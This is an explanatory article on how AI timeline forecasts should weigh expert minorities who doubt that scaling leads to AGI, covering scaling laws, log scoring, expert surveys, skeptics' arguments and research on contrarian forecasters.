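# How AI timeline forecasts should weigh expert minorities who dispute scaling

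## Timeline forecasts and the dispute over scaling

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when artificial intelligence reaches a defined level of capability. Forecasters most often choose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, though nearly all of them define it slightly differently. Governments, investors and AI companies use these forecasts to judge how soon they should prepare. Published forecasts differ by decades. Differing definitions explain part of the spread, and much of the rest comes from experts disagreeing over whether developers can reach AGI by enlarging the kinds of system they already know how to build. Anyone who combines the experts' views into one forecast has to decide how much weight to give the dissenters.

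### A distribution and not a date

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a survey of the institute's standing panel from April and May 2026. The survey asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would probably happen if it did. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert put the chance of such agreement at 80%. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

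Multiplying through by 80% gives a rough distribution, with about a 20% chance that AGI arrives in each of four periods (up to 2039, 2039 to 2050, 2050 to 2065, and 2065 to 2100) and about a 20% chance that it does not arrive before 2100. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers cannot always be multiplied this way. The headline year, 2050, is the midpoint only for futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. Across all futures, the midpoint is around 2057, if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

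A single date omits most of a forecast, and what it conveys depends on which date the reader picks. The median is the time by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival, while the modal year is the single most likely year. When a distribution has a long late tail, the mode usually comes before the median. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, explained this in January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, after several newspapers had compared the group's old modal year with newer medians. The median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 in nine months, which is a real delay but a smaller one than the mismatched comparison implies.

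Means can also mislead. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Respondents could name any year up to 5000, and the mean of the 50% answers was 2081, four decades after the median.

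### Scaling and scaling laws

Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power ("compute"), data and training within broadly existing methods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes AI's recent success to scaling. Developers have trained ever larger models, meaning models with more parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), on ever more data and compute. Lately they also use more compute while a model works on an answer.

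This strategy relies on measured patterns called scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss falls along a smooth curve called a power law as model size, data or compute grows, as long as the other inputs keep up. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.67, and then to 2.38 with another tenfold increase.

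The same exponent implies that halving the loss requires about a million times as much compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, and a millionfold increase takes between eight and nine years.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) argues that the 11% result matters because the power laws hold over many orders of magnitude, so developers can use cheap small models to predict the performance of a very expensive one. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that extra compute should go mostly into larger models, but later researchers found that the large models of the time, including GPT-3, had trained on too little data for their size. The loss also has a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the law as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where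 C is compute and L∞ is the floor, so extra compute shrinks only the part of the loss above it.

Predicting a model's abilities from its loss is much less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scaling laws as empirical patterns that may not hold beyond the range observed so far, and cites GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it had improved about as the laws predicted. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models trained with similar amounts of compute differ substantially in reasoning and in following instructions, partly because of further training. Nobody has established what loss, if any, corresponds to AGI.

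Scaling optimists expect scaling, along with ordinary improvements, to produce human-level AI. Architectural skeptics believe current designs lack something essential that scaling will not supply. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, argues that language models have no adequate model of the world.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the dispute over scaling arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They say the optimists' view implies AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Among skeptics, the view that a few targeted design changes would be enough implies the mid-2030s to 2040s, and the view that deep learning has fundamental limits implies the 2050s or later. Both camps expect loss and benchmark scores to keep improving, so further improvement does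 little to settle the dispute.

### Calibration and the log score

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Out of 200 such events, about 140 should happen. If only 100 do, the forecaster was overconfident.

Checking calibration requires many resolved questions, and as Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody has a track record on AGI because it is a one-time event that has not occurred. Good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to AGI forecasts. A single outcome also reveals very little. The machines Müller and Bostrom asked about had not appeared by the end of 2022, which is consistent with their respondents' 10% estimate but would also have been consistent with 1% or 30%. Moreover, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated but useless by answering every question with the overall rate at which the events occur.

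The log score fixes that problem by measuring how much probability each forecast gave to what happened. It equals minus the natural logarithm of that probability, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores −ln 0.70 = 0.36 if the event happens and −ln 0.30 = 1.20 if it does not.

Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.61, where lower is better. Stating 90% to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.76, and retreating to 50% raises it to 0.69. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the general principle that under a strictly proper score, such as the log score, the forecaster's honest probability is the single best answer. A cruder score that checked only whether the forecast was on the right side of 50% would treat 51% and 99% the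 same.

*A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes that a forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance and then sees it happen receives an infinite penalty. This matters for anyone tempted to dismiss one of the camps in the scaling dispute outright.

According to *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), scores on several independent questions add up, and the total ranks forecasters by the probability they gave to everything that happened. The rule extends to a whole timeline because the score depends only on the probability given to the period in which AGI arrives. On the expert panel's rough five-way split, each outcome would score −ln 0.20 = 1.61.

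Machine-learning researchers train neural networks on the log score too, but call it cross-entropy, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains. Kaplan and colleagues measured this loss, so a scaling curve plots a language model's average log score for forecasting the next token.

### How much the weight matters

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four OECD scenarios for 2030: progress stalls, slows, continues at its rapid pace, or accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at most or all kinds of task. It treats all four as plausible and finds little expert consensus on which is most likely. The scenarios are useful for planning, but they are not a forecast unless someone assigns a probability to each.

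Suppose optimists give an 80% probability to AGI by a given year and skeptics give 10%. If the skeptics get weight w, a weighted average (the simplest of several possible formulas) gives 0.80 × (1 − w) + 0.10 × w, or 0.80 − 0.70w.

| Skeptics' weight | Combined forecast | Log score if AGI arrives by then | Log score if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 30% | 59% | 0.53 | 0.89 |
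| 50% | 45% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 31% | 1.17 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 17% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

As the skeptics' weight increases, the forecast falls from 73% to 17%, even though neither camp's estimate changes. It crosses 50% when their weight reaches about 43%. Refining the camps' estimates affects the forecast far less. If the optimists raised theirs from 80% to 90%, a forecast with equal weights would rise by only five points.

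Equal weights look attractive in the table because they avoid the worst scores in either direction. This is a reason to be cautious about extreme weights, but it is not evidence that the two camps are equally likely to be right. A forecaster who uses equal weights by default is still choosing how much weight to give each camp.

### Sufficiency, arrival and social change

People arguing about timelines often conflate whether scaling is sufficient, when AGI will come, and how fast society will change. Someone can doubt that scaling is sufficient and still expect AGI soon, or expect AGI soon and still think society will change slowly.

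Even if scaling is sufficient for AGI, a lack of funding could delay it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the compute cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million, with $1 billion to $10 billion projected for the next generation, and warned that companies may cut back sharply if revenue does not follow. If scaling is insufficient, AGI could still come fairly soon, provided researchers find the missing piece quickly. A skeptic of current architectures who expects a breakthrough in the 2030s may well forecast an earlier date than a scaling optimist who expects funding to run out.

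Social change is a further step removed. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. They observe that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be correct. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so past lags may be a poor guide, although signing up for a chatbot requires far less change than reorganizing a factory.

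Confusing the pace of AI progress with the pace of social change can distort a count of the camps. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but expect human and organizational change to determine how fast society is transformed. Their forecast of slow social change is therefore no reason to count them as architectural skeptics.

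Wording alone can change forecast dates substantially. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for full automation of labor it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to the economic deployment that full automation would require and partly to respondents' sensitivity to question framing. Under either explanation, averaging dates from the two questions would be a mistake. Forecasters should apply the weights they give each camp to whether scaling is sufficient, use a distribution of dates for when the capability arrives, and forecast the pace of social change separately.

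To build a timeline forecast, a forecaster first words the disputed claim exactly and counts who disputes it. The forecaster then looks at how often expert minorities have turned out right, both in general and in past disputes over method in AI. Experts' predictions of one another's answers and forecasters' records on AI questions also inform the weights. The forecaster next chooses a formula, sets the skeptics' weight and revises it as evidence arrives, then works through a forecast and finally judges what the evidence supports.

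## State the disputed claim and count who disputes it

Architectural skeptics are a minority in some groups of experts and a large majority in others, and the count also depends on the exact claim the experts are asked about. A forecaster who wants to give "the minority" some weight first has to specify the group and the claim.

### Three groups and three different questions

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) suggests that scaling optimists are the minority. The AAAI surveyed its community for a report it published in March 2025, and 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

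AAAI (2025) received answers from 475 people, of whom 67% were affiliated mainly with academia and 19% with corporate research. About 20% were students, and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose public perceptions of AI, and 31% chose robots and other embodied systems. If the share who answered the AGI questions was within that range, the 76% who doubted that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI came from a group of somewhere between 147 and 261 people. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the figure as 76% of all 475. The article also replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models (LLMs), but someone can expect LLMs to fall short and still have confidence in other current approaches, such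 as training on video or by trial and error.

The AAAI wording sets no date and attaches no number to "unlikely", so a respondent who saw a 40% chance and one who saw a 2% chance could both be among the 76%. "Scaling up" is also ambiguous. Someone who expects larger models plus ordinary improvements to reach AGI could still answer "unlikely" if they took the phrase to mean only making models larger. LeCun used similarly narrow wording in early 2025, when he said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). Few people at the leading companies would defend a plan to do only that.

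The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered a different question: whether and when most of its members will agree that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of LEAP's eighth survey, from spring 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most members will agree, with a median year of 2050. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, gave the same chance and a median year of 2047. The panel is broader than AAAI's sample. At launch, its experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers.

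These dates do not show how many panelists are architectural skeptics. An expert might answer 2050 because they believe deep learning has a basic flaw, because they think investors may lose patience, or because the institute's definition is strict. The forecasts also vary widely around the median. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

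The AI Futures Project gave much earlier dates in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance of "top-expert-dominating AI" before 2028, meaning AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

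| Group | Claim | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAAI respondents, published March 2025 | Scaling up current AI approaches will yield AGI (no date) | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely |
| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | Most panelists will agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median year 2050 if so |
| LEAP superforecasters, April to May 2026 | Same claim | 80% before 2100; median year 2047 if so |
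| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

Different definitions explain some of the gap between these answers. A superhuman AI researcher only has to excel at one line of work, so it could exist years before AGI in LEAP's sense. The gap is harder to explain this way for top-expert-dominating AI, which requires at least as much skill as LEAP's AGI, although it has no cost limit and does not depend on a panel's agreement. Lifland and colleagues give it at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The panel answered half a year earlier, which may explain some of the gap, but most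 of it looks like real disagreement.

Sorting individuals into camps is no easier. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, called today's systems "nowhere near" AGI, and LeCun said that LLMs will never reach humanlike intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported both as saying that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence. But someone can think current systems are far from AGI and still have high hopes for their successors. A few months earlier, Hassabis had said that AGI might be five to ten years away. LeCun is clearly an architectural skeptic, but these statements don't make Hassabis one.

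### What the skeptics say is missing

Skeptics disagree with one another about what current designs lack, so evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

LeCun argues that next-word prediction works well where sequences are fairly predictable, as in programming and mathematics, but that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. In Seoul in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere and in all conditions. He wants developers to build world models, systems that learn physical laws and causal relations and use them to predict the results of an action. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* makes the related argument that AI models cannot learn from video in anything like the way they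 learn from text, and that more compute or data will not remove the obstacle, because it is not a shortage of either.

Optimists can accept much of LeCun's argument and keep their dates. LEAP's definition of AGI covers mainly non-physical occupations, so a system could meet it without being able to drive. LeCun grants that LLMs are strong at programming and mathematics, which are a large part of AI research. If AI systems take over that research, they might find the missing world model themselves. His argument therefore weighs more against forecasts of capable household robots than against forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. It still applies in part to office work, because planning a project or negotiating also requires understanding cause and effect. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI takes a middle position. It argues that systems that only read or watch typically learn correlations,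 while systems that act can test causal models, but it describes a body as sufficient for this ability, not strictly necessary.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since long before LLMs that neural networks pick up statistical patterns without reliably grasping abstract rules. On this view, LLMs invent facts and fail oddly on unfamiliar problems because of their design, and larger models will make fewer of these errors but still won't be dependable. Marcus would combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which work on explicit rules and logical statements. Many researchers are sympathetic. In an AAAI survey, 61.8% of respondents said that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning. The AAAI report's chapter on reasoning describes what LLMs do as "plausible" reasoning, with no guarantee of correctness.

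The optimists' best reply comes from mathematics, where a single false step ruins a proof. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) cites this proof in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, along with an earlier, computer-checked AI proof that settled another Millennium Prize problem. A system that could only imitate familiar patterns would be unlikely to get so far. Marcus can reply that a proof checker is itself a symbolic system. A skeptic can then describe an LLM that works with a proof checker as the hybrid Marcus has been asking for, while an optimist can describe it as a scaled-up LLM with a tool, so the two may disagree about who was right even if they agree on every fact about the system.

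François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. By this standard, a model that needs a million examples to learn what a person learns from three is not very intelligent, however well it performs afterwards. He designed a set of puzzles called ARC to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

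LLMs did badly on ARC for years, until OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the original version in December 2024, using a very large amount of compute per puzzle. Chollet accepted this as a genuine breakthrough but denied that it amounted to AGI, and three months later he and his colleagues released a harder version of the test. Optimists also argue that a developer pays for training once and can then run any number of copies, so a slow learner may still be cheaper than a person. This argument is convincing for work that supplies plenty of examples, such as routine programming, but less convincing for jobs that people mostly learn by doing them, in one workplace, from a handful of cases.

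AAAI's panel of researchers listed further weaknesses, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory of past episodes. Todd (2026) gives a general reply to such lists in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In March 2025 he had argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining (initial training on large amounts of data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), extra compute when answering, and "scaffolding" (software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). By October 2026 all four were still working, and progress had been faster than most forecasters expected.

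Todd's reply is a good answer to skeptics who expected progress to have stalled by now, but a weaker one to those who expected steady progress that stops short of AGI. It also stretches the meaning of scaling by including scaffolding, which does not enlarge anything. Optimists can reasonably count such additions as ordinary improvements, but they need to specify in advance which ones count. If every method that developers later adopt counts as scaling, no outcome could prove the optimists wrong.

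Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make none of these arguments. They expect fast progress in capabilities but slow social change. Williams calls such positions "responsible AI scepticism" and counts Narayanan among those who hold them. As Williams describes them, responsible sceptics accept that AI is progressing rapidly and do not predict that deep learning will soon hit a wall, but they question the speed and scale of its consequences. Williams leans toward this view but says that none of the arguments for it is decisive.

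The best answer to them is that AI research happens inside a few companies, which can adopt their own tools at once. Lifland and colleagues infer from estimates by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Slow adoption in hospitals and schools would not delay this research, though it could still postpone most of the effects the public would notice.

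### Why a headcount is not a weight

Even with a clear claim, the share of experts who endorse it would be a poor guide to the probability that it is true, partly because experts choose whether to answer. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the AAAI chapter that the roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired, warns about this in its own results. In its survey, 79% of respondents denied that current perceptions of AI match reality, but researchers annoyed by hype had the most reason to answer questions about it. The AGI questions may have attracted doubters in the same way. People who publish timeline models are also a selected group, since someone who thinks AGI is distant has little reason to spend months modeling its arrival. General impressions can't replace a survey, because experts can badly misjudge their colleagues' opinions, as a 2022 survey of language researchers found.

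Experts on both sides can also have money at stake. Fortune noted in 2025 that predictions of imminent AGI from company leaders, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware and energy. Among the skeptics, LeCun left Meta to build world models at a startup, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), and he was raising $1 billion for it when he warned of an AI bubble (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*).

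It is hard to tell how much such interests distort forecasts. In LEAP's first three waves, the institute made 408 comparisons between categories of expert, such as industry staff and economists. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. This is some evidence that working in the industry does not by itself make people expect faster progress. However, only 20 of the panel's 76 industry experts worked for the five leading AI companies, and a chief executive raising money faces stronger pressures than a researcher filling in a survey.

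The most important problem with a headcount is that experts influence one another and learn from the same sources. The AAAI report says that AI went through several "winters", when overpromising led to a collapse in funding, and that the community learned from them to avoid speculating about the future. Thousands of academics may have picked up that caution from the same few episodes. On the other side, Williams notes that many people in AI safety, and in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, have come to share a belief in imminent superintelligence. The AI Futures forecast had six authors, who all moved to 2027. One METR report was the largest single influence on them, so an error in it would have pushed all six in the same direction.

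In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. He argued that the number of experts on each side matters only as far as their judgments are independent. One more expert's agreement is evidence for a claim only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. A thousand disciples who repeat whatever their guru says therefore provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

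Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and an expert would endorse it 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The expert's endorsement doubles the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. An endorsement from a second, equally reliable and independent expert would double them again to 4 to 1, or 80%. A disciple who would agree with the first expert whether or not the claim was true would leave the probability at 67%.

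Jennifer Lackey replied in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that few real experts behave like disciples. People who rely on someone else's view usually still judge whether that person is trustworthy and watch for errors, so their agreement is some evidence for the view. Suppose a colleague, after hearing the first expert, would agree 90% of the time if the claim were true but only 60% if it were false. The colleague's agreement then multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the probability from 67% to 75%. Lackey is right about most working scientists, and Goldman's test can accommodate her point because it gives partial credit to partly independent agreement, though forecasters still have to estimate how much.

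### The effective number of experts

Statisticians have a simple formula for this. Suppose that n experts each estimate the same quantity, such as the year AGI arrives, that their errors all have the same variance σ², and that r is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. The error of their average then has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With m fully independent experts it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts:

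m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of experts is 100/(1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 3.3, for 100 experts with r = 0.3, and 5/(1 + 4 × 0.1), or about 3.6, for 5 experts with r = 0.1. Five dissenters who think fairly independently can therefore provide slightly more information than a hundred experts who share most of their training and sources.

| Average correlation of errors | 5 experts | 100 experts | 475 experts |
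| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0 | 100 | 475 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

As a group grows, its effective number of experts approaches 1/r but never exceeds it, where r is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 experts to AAAI's 475 adds almost nothing to the effective number. If the errors of the six AI Futures authors had a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess, they would count as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.8), or 1.2 experts.

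The formula is easy to misuse in favor of dissenters. The five in the example matched the hundred only because they had a lower correlation, and a small group does not necessarily have one. At a correlation of 0.3, the five would count as only 2.3 independent experts. Skeptics read one another and react to the same model failures. LeCun, Marcus and Chollet each name a different missing ingredient, which is some evidence that they reached their doubts separately, but it does not measure their correlation. Nobody can calculate r for AGI forecasts yet, because the errors are still unknown. Forecasters can estimate it from AI questions that have already resolved and from the reasons experts give for their answers. Close agreement does not prove that experts' errors are highly correlated, since experts also agree when they are all correct.

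The effective number measures how precise a group's average is, so effective numbers of 3.6 and 3.3 do not mean that the smaller group has a 52% chance of being right. The formula also does not account for bias that all the experts share. If their dates are ten years too early on average, adding experts only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### How to make the claim checkable

Before asking experts for probabilities, a forecaster needs a claim that can turn out true or false. Prominent forecasts often lack one. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction comes without a definition, so it is unclear how anyone could score it a year later. Yet Benaich takes scoring seriously. He marked two of the previous year's ten predictions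 right, five partly right and three wrong, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them.

"Scaling will not get there" is vaguer still. It names no outcome, no methods and no date. The following steps repair it.

1. Replace "there" with a test. LEAP's definition is a good start because it specifies the occupations, the share of tasks, the level of skill and the cost. Use a single version of it everywhere. The institute's article on wave 8 gives the full definition, with its 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote paraphrases it as beating "the top human performance", which is a higher bar.

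2. List the methods that count as scaling, and have an optimist and a skeptic agree on the list beforehand. It might include neural networks that train on text, images and video, reinforcement learning, extra compute at the time of answering, and tools such as proof checkers. It might exclude systems that keep changing their own parameters as they work, or that rely on a separately trained world model of the kind LeCun proposes.

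3. Make sure that scaling gets a fair trial. If funding dries up in 2028 and AGI does not arrive, the skeptics' claim will look true for a reason that has nothing to do with architecture. A condition about compute prevents this. At the recent growth rate of about fivefold a year, a thousandfold increase in training compute takes a little over four years.

4. Set a date, and say what happens if a condition fails. The AI Futures forecasts hold only without a deliberate slowdown, so a slowdown would leave them unscored, and readers should know this in advance.

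5. Name the judges, and keep the respondents' beliefs about AI separate from their beliefs about the judges.

The last of these steps is easy to get wrong. An early LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, describe AI progress as "rapid". The institute's report at first presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance that progress would be rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows why the two differ. Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects the panel to choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. The institute corrected its report and explained that it asks about the panel's future verdict so that it can score the answers later. titotal suggests asking experts for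 both their own probability and a forecast of the verdict. The 80% in wave 8 likewise includes the chance that most panelists wrongly agree.

With these repairs, "scaling will not get there" might become the following claim:

*If, by the end of 2031, some developer has trained a model with at least 1,000 times the compute of the largest training run of 2026, then at the end of 2032 no system that uses only the listed methods will outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each of 50 mainly non-physical occupations, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Three named judges will pick the occupations at random and decide by majority.*

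The claim has weaknesses. Fifty occupations are only a sample, and the tests would be expensive. A system that arrived in 2033 would weaken the skeptics' case but would not lower their score, so a forecaster can ask about several dates to account for late arrivals. If nobody reaches the compute threshold, the claim is void. If the only system that passes relies on a method from the excluded list, the claim is scored in the skeptics' favor.

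Each expert can now give a probability instead of a label. A committed skeptic might give the claim 95% and a committed optimist 20%. An expert who gives it 55% fits neither label, and the forecaster can use that number directly.

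## Find out how often expert minorities turn out right

Once experts have put probabilities on the same claim, a forecaster must decide how far to trust the ones who disagree with most of their colleagues. The record of expert minorities in other fields is the obvious place to start. Nobody has listed all such minorities and counted how many were right, but there are partial records, mainly from economics, finance and medicine, and some experiments on small groups.

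### Contrarian economists and bold analysts

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, examined forecasts of interest rates and inflation that professional economists gave to the Wall Street Journal. They found that the economists who correctly called extreme outcomes tended to be bad forecasters in general. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reported that the economist with the most correct extreme calls (six) missed the actual outcomes by 41.5% on average, while the others missed by 17.4%. The economists who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall.

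Sung Won Sohn, for example, made the most accurate forecast of the economists in the last period of the data, predicting high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited a visit to a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme calls. Suppose that 10% of forecasters are reckless and predict an extreme outcome half the time, whatever the evidence. The other 90% are careful, and because extreme outcomes are hard to foresee, each predicts only 5% of those that occur. When an extreme outcome occurs, the reckless forecasters who predicted it make up 5% of the profession (0.10 × 0.50), and the careful ones who predicted it make up 4.5% (0.90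 × 0.05). So 53% of the forecasters who got it right are reckless, even though only 10% of the profession is.

As a reviewer at the blog Daily Speculations objected, the forecasts Denrell and Fang studied run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and the 41.5% belongs to one person. But Clements (2022), in *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, found much the same over 27 years. He studied the 50 economists who answered the US Survey of Professional Forecasters most often between 1990 and 2017, a period with 107 quarterly surveys. For each economist's forecasts of output, consumption and investment, he measured the average distance from the consensus and the average error, adjusting both for quarters that everyone found difficult.

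The economists who strayed furthest from the consensus tended to make the largest errors. The rank correlation between distance from the consensus and error was 0.91–0.93 for forecasts of the current quarter and 0.77–0.82 for forecasts a year ahead, depending on how Clements measured error (a correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical). When Clements corrected the errors that some economists could have corrected themselves by studying their own past forecasts, the correlations stayed positive but fell to 0.72–0.77 for the current quarter and 0.41–0.44 for a year ahead.

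The economists furthest from the consensus in the first half of the period also tended to be furthest from it in the second half, with a correlation of about 0.55. Clements concluded that they did not have better information than everyone else. Some may have wanted to stand out. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann found that forecasters of housing starts scatter their forecasts away from the consensus, possibly for strategic reasons, and that in Canada and the United States more scattering went with lower accuracy.

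Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. A dissenter beats the consensus only when the outcome falls on the dissenter's side of the midpoint between the two forecasts. If the consensus date for AGI is 2050 and a dissenter says 2090, the dissenter will be closer only if AGI arrives after 2070. People who stray from the consensus in random directions will therefore do worse on average, and the further they stray, the worse they will do.

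By the same arithmetic, an inaccurate dissenter can still improve a forecast. A forecaster who moves only a tenth of the way from the consensus toward the dissenter, to 2054, beats the consensus if AGI arrives after 2052. Clements's results are a good reason not to adopt a contrarian's forecast outright, but they don't show that it should get no weight.

Findings on stock analysts seem at first to contradict those on economists. In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, Clement and Tse (2005) classified analysts' forecasts of company earnings as bold or herding and found that the bold ones were more accurate. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a larger brokerage, and less likely if they followed many industries.

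Most of the conflict comes from differences in what counted as bold. Clement and Tse called a forecast bold if it was above both the analyst's own previous forecast and the consensus, or below both. An analyst who raises an estimate from $2.00 a share to $2.05 when the consensus is $2.01 counts as bold, despite being only four cents above the consensus. Such a revision often means that the analyst has just learned something about the company. Clements, by contrast, ranked people by how far their forecasts habitually were from everyone else's, and Denrell and Fang identified people by their successful extreme forecasts. Small departures prompted by new information can therefore tend to be right even if large or habitual ones tend to be wrong.

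Even among stock analysts, boldness is not a reliable sign of accuracy. *Local versus foreign analysts' forecast accuracy* (2021) cites several studies in which herding improved forecasts.

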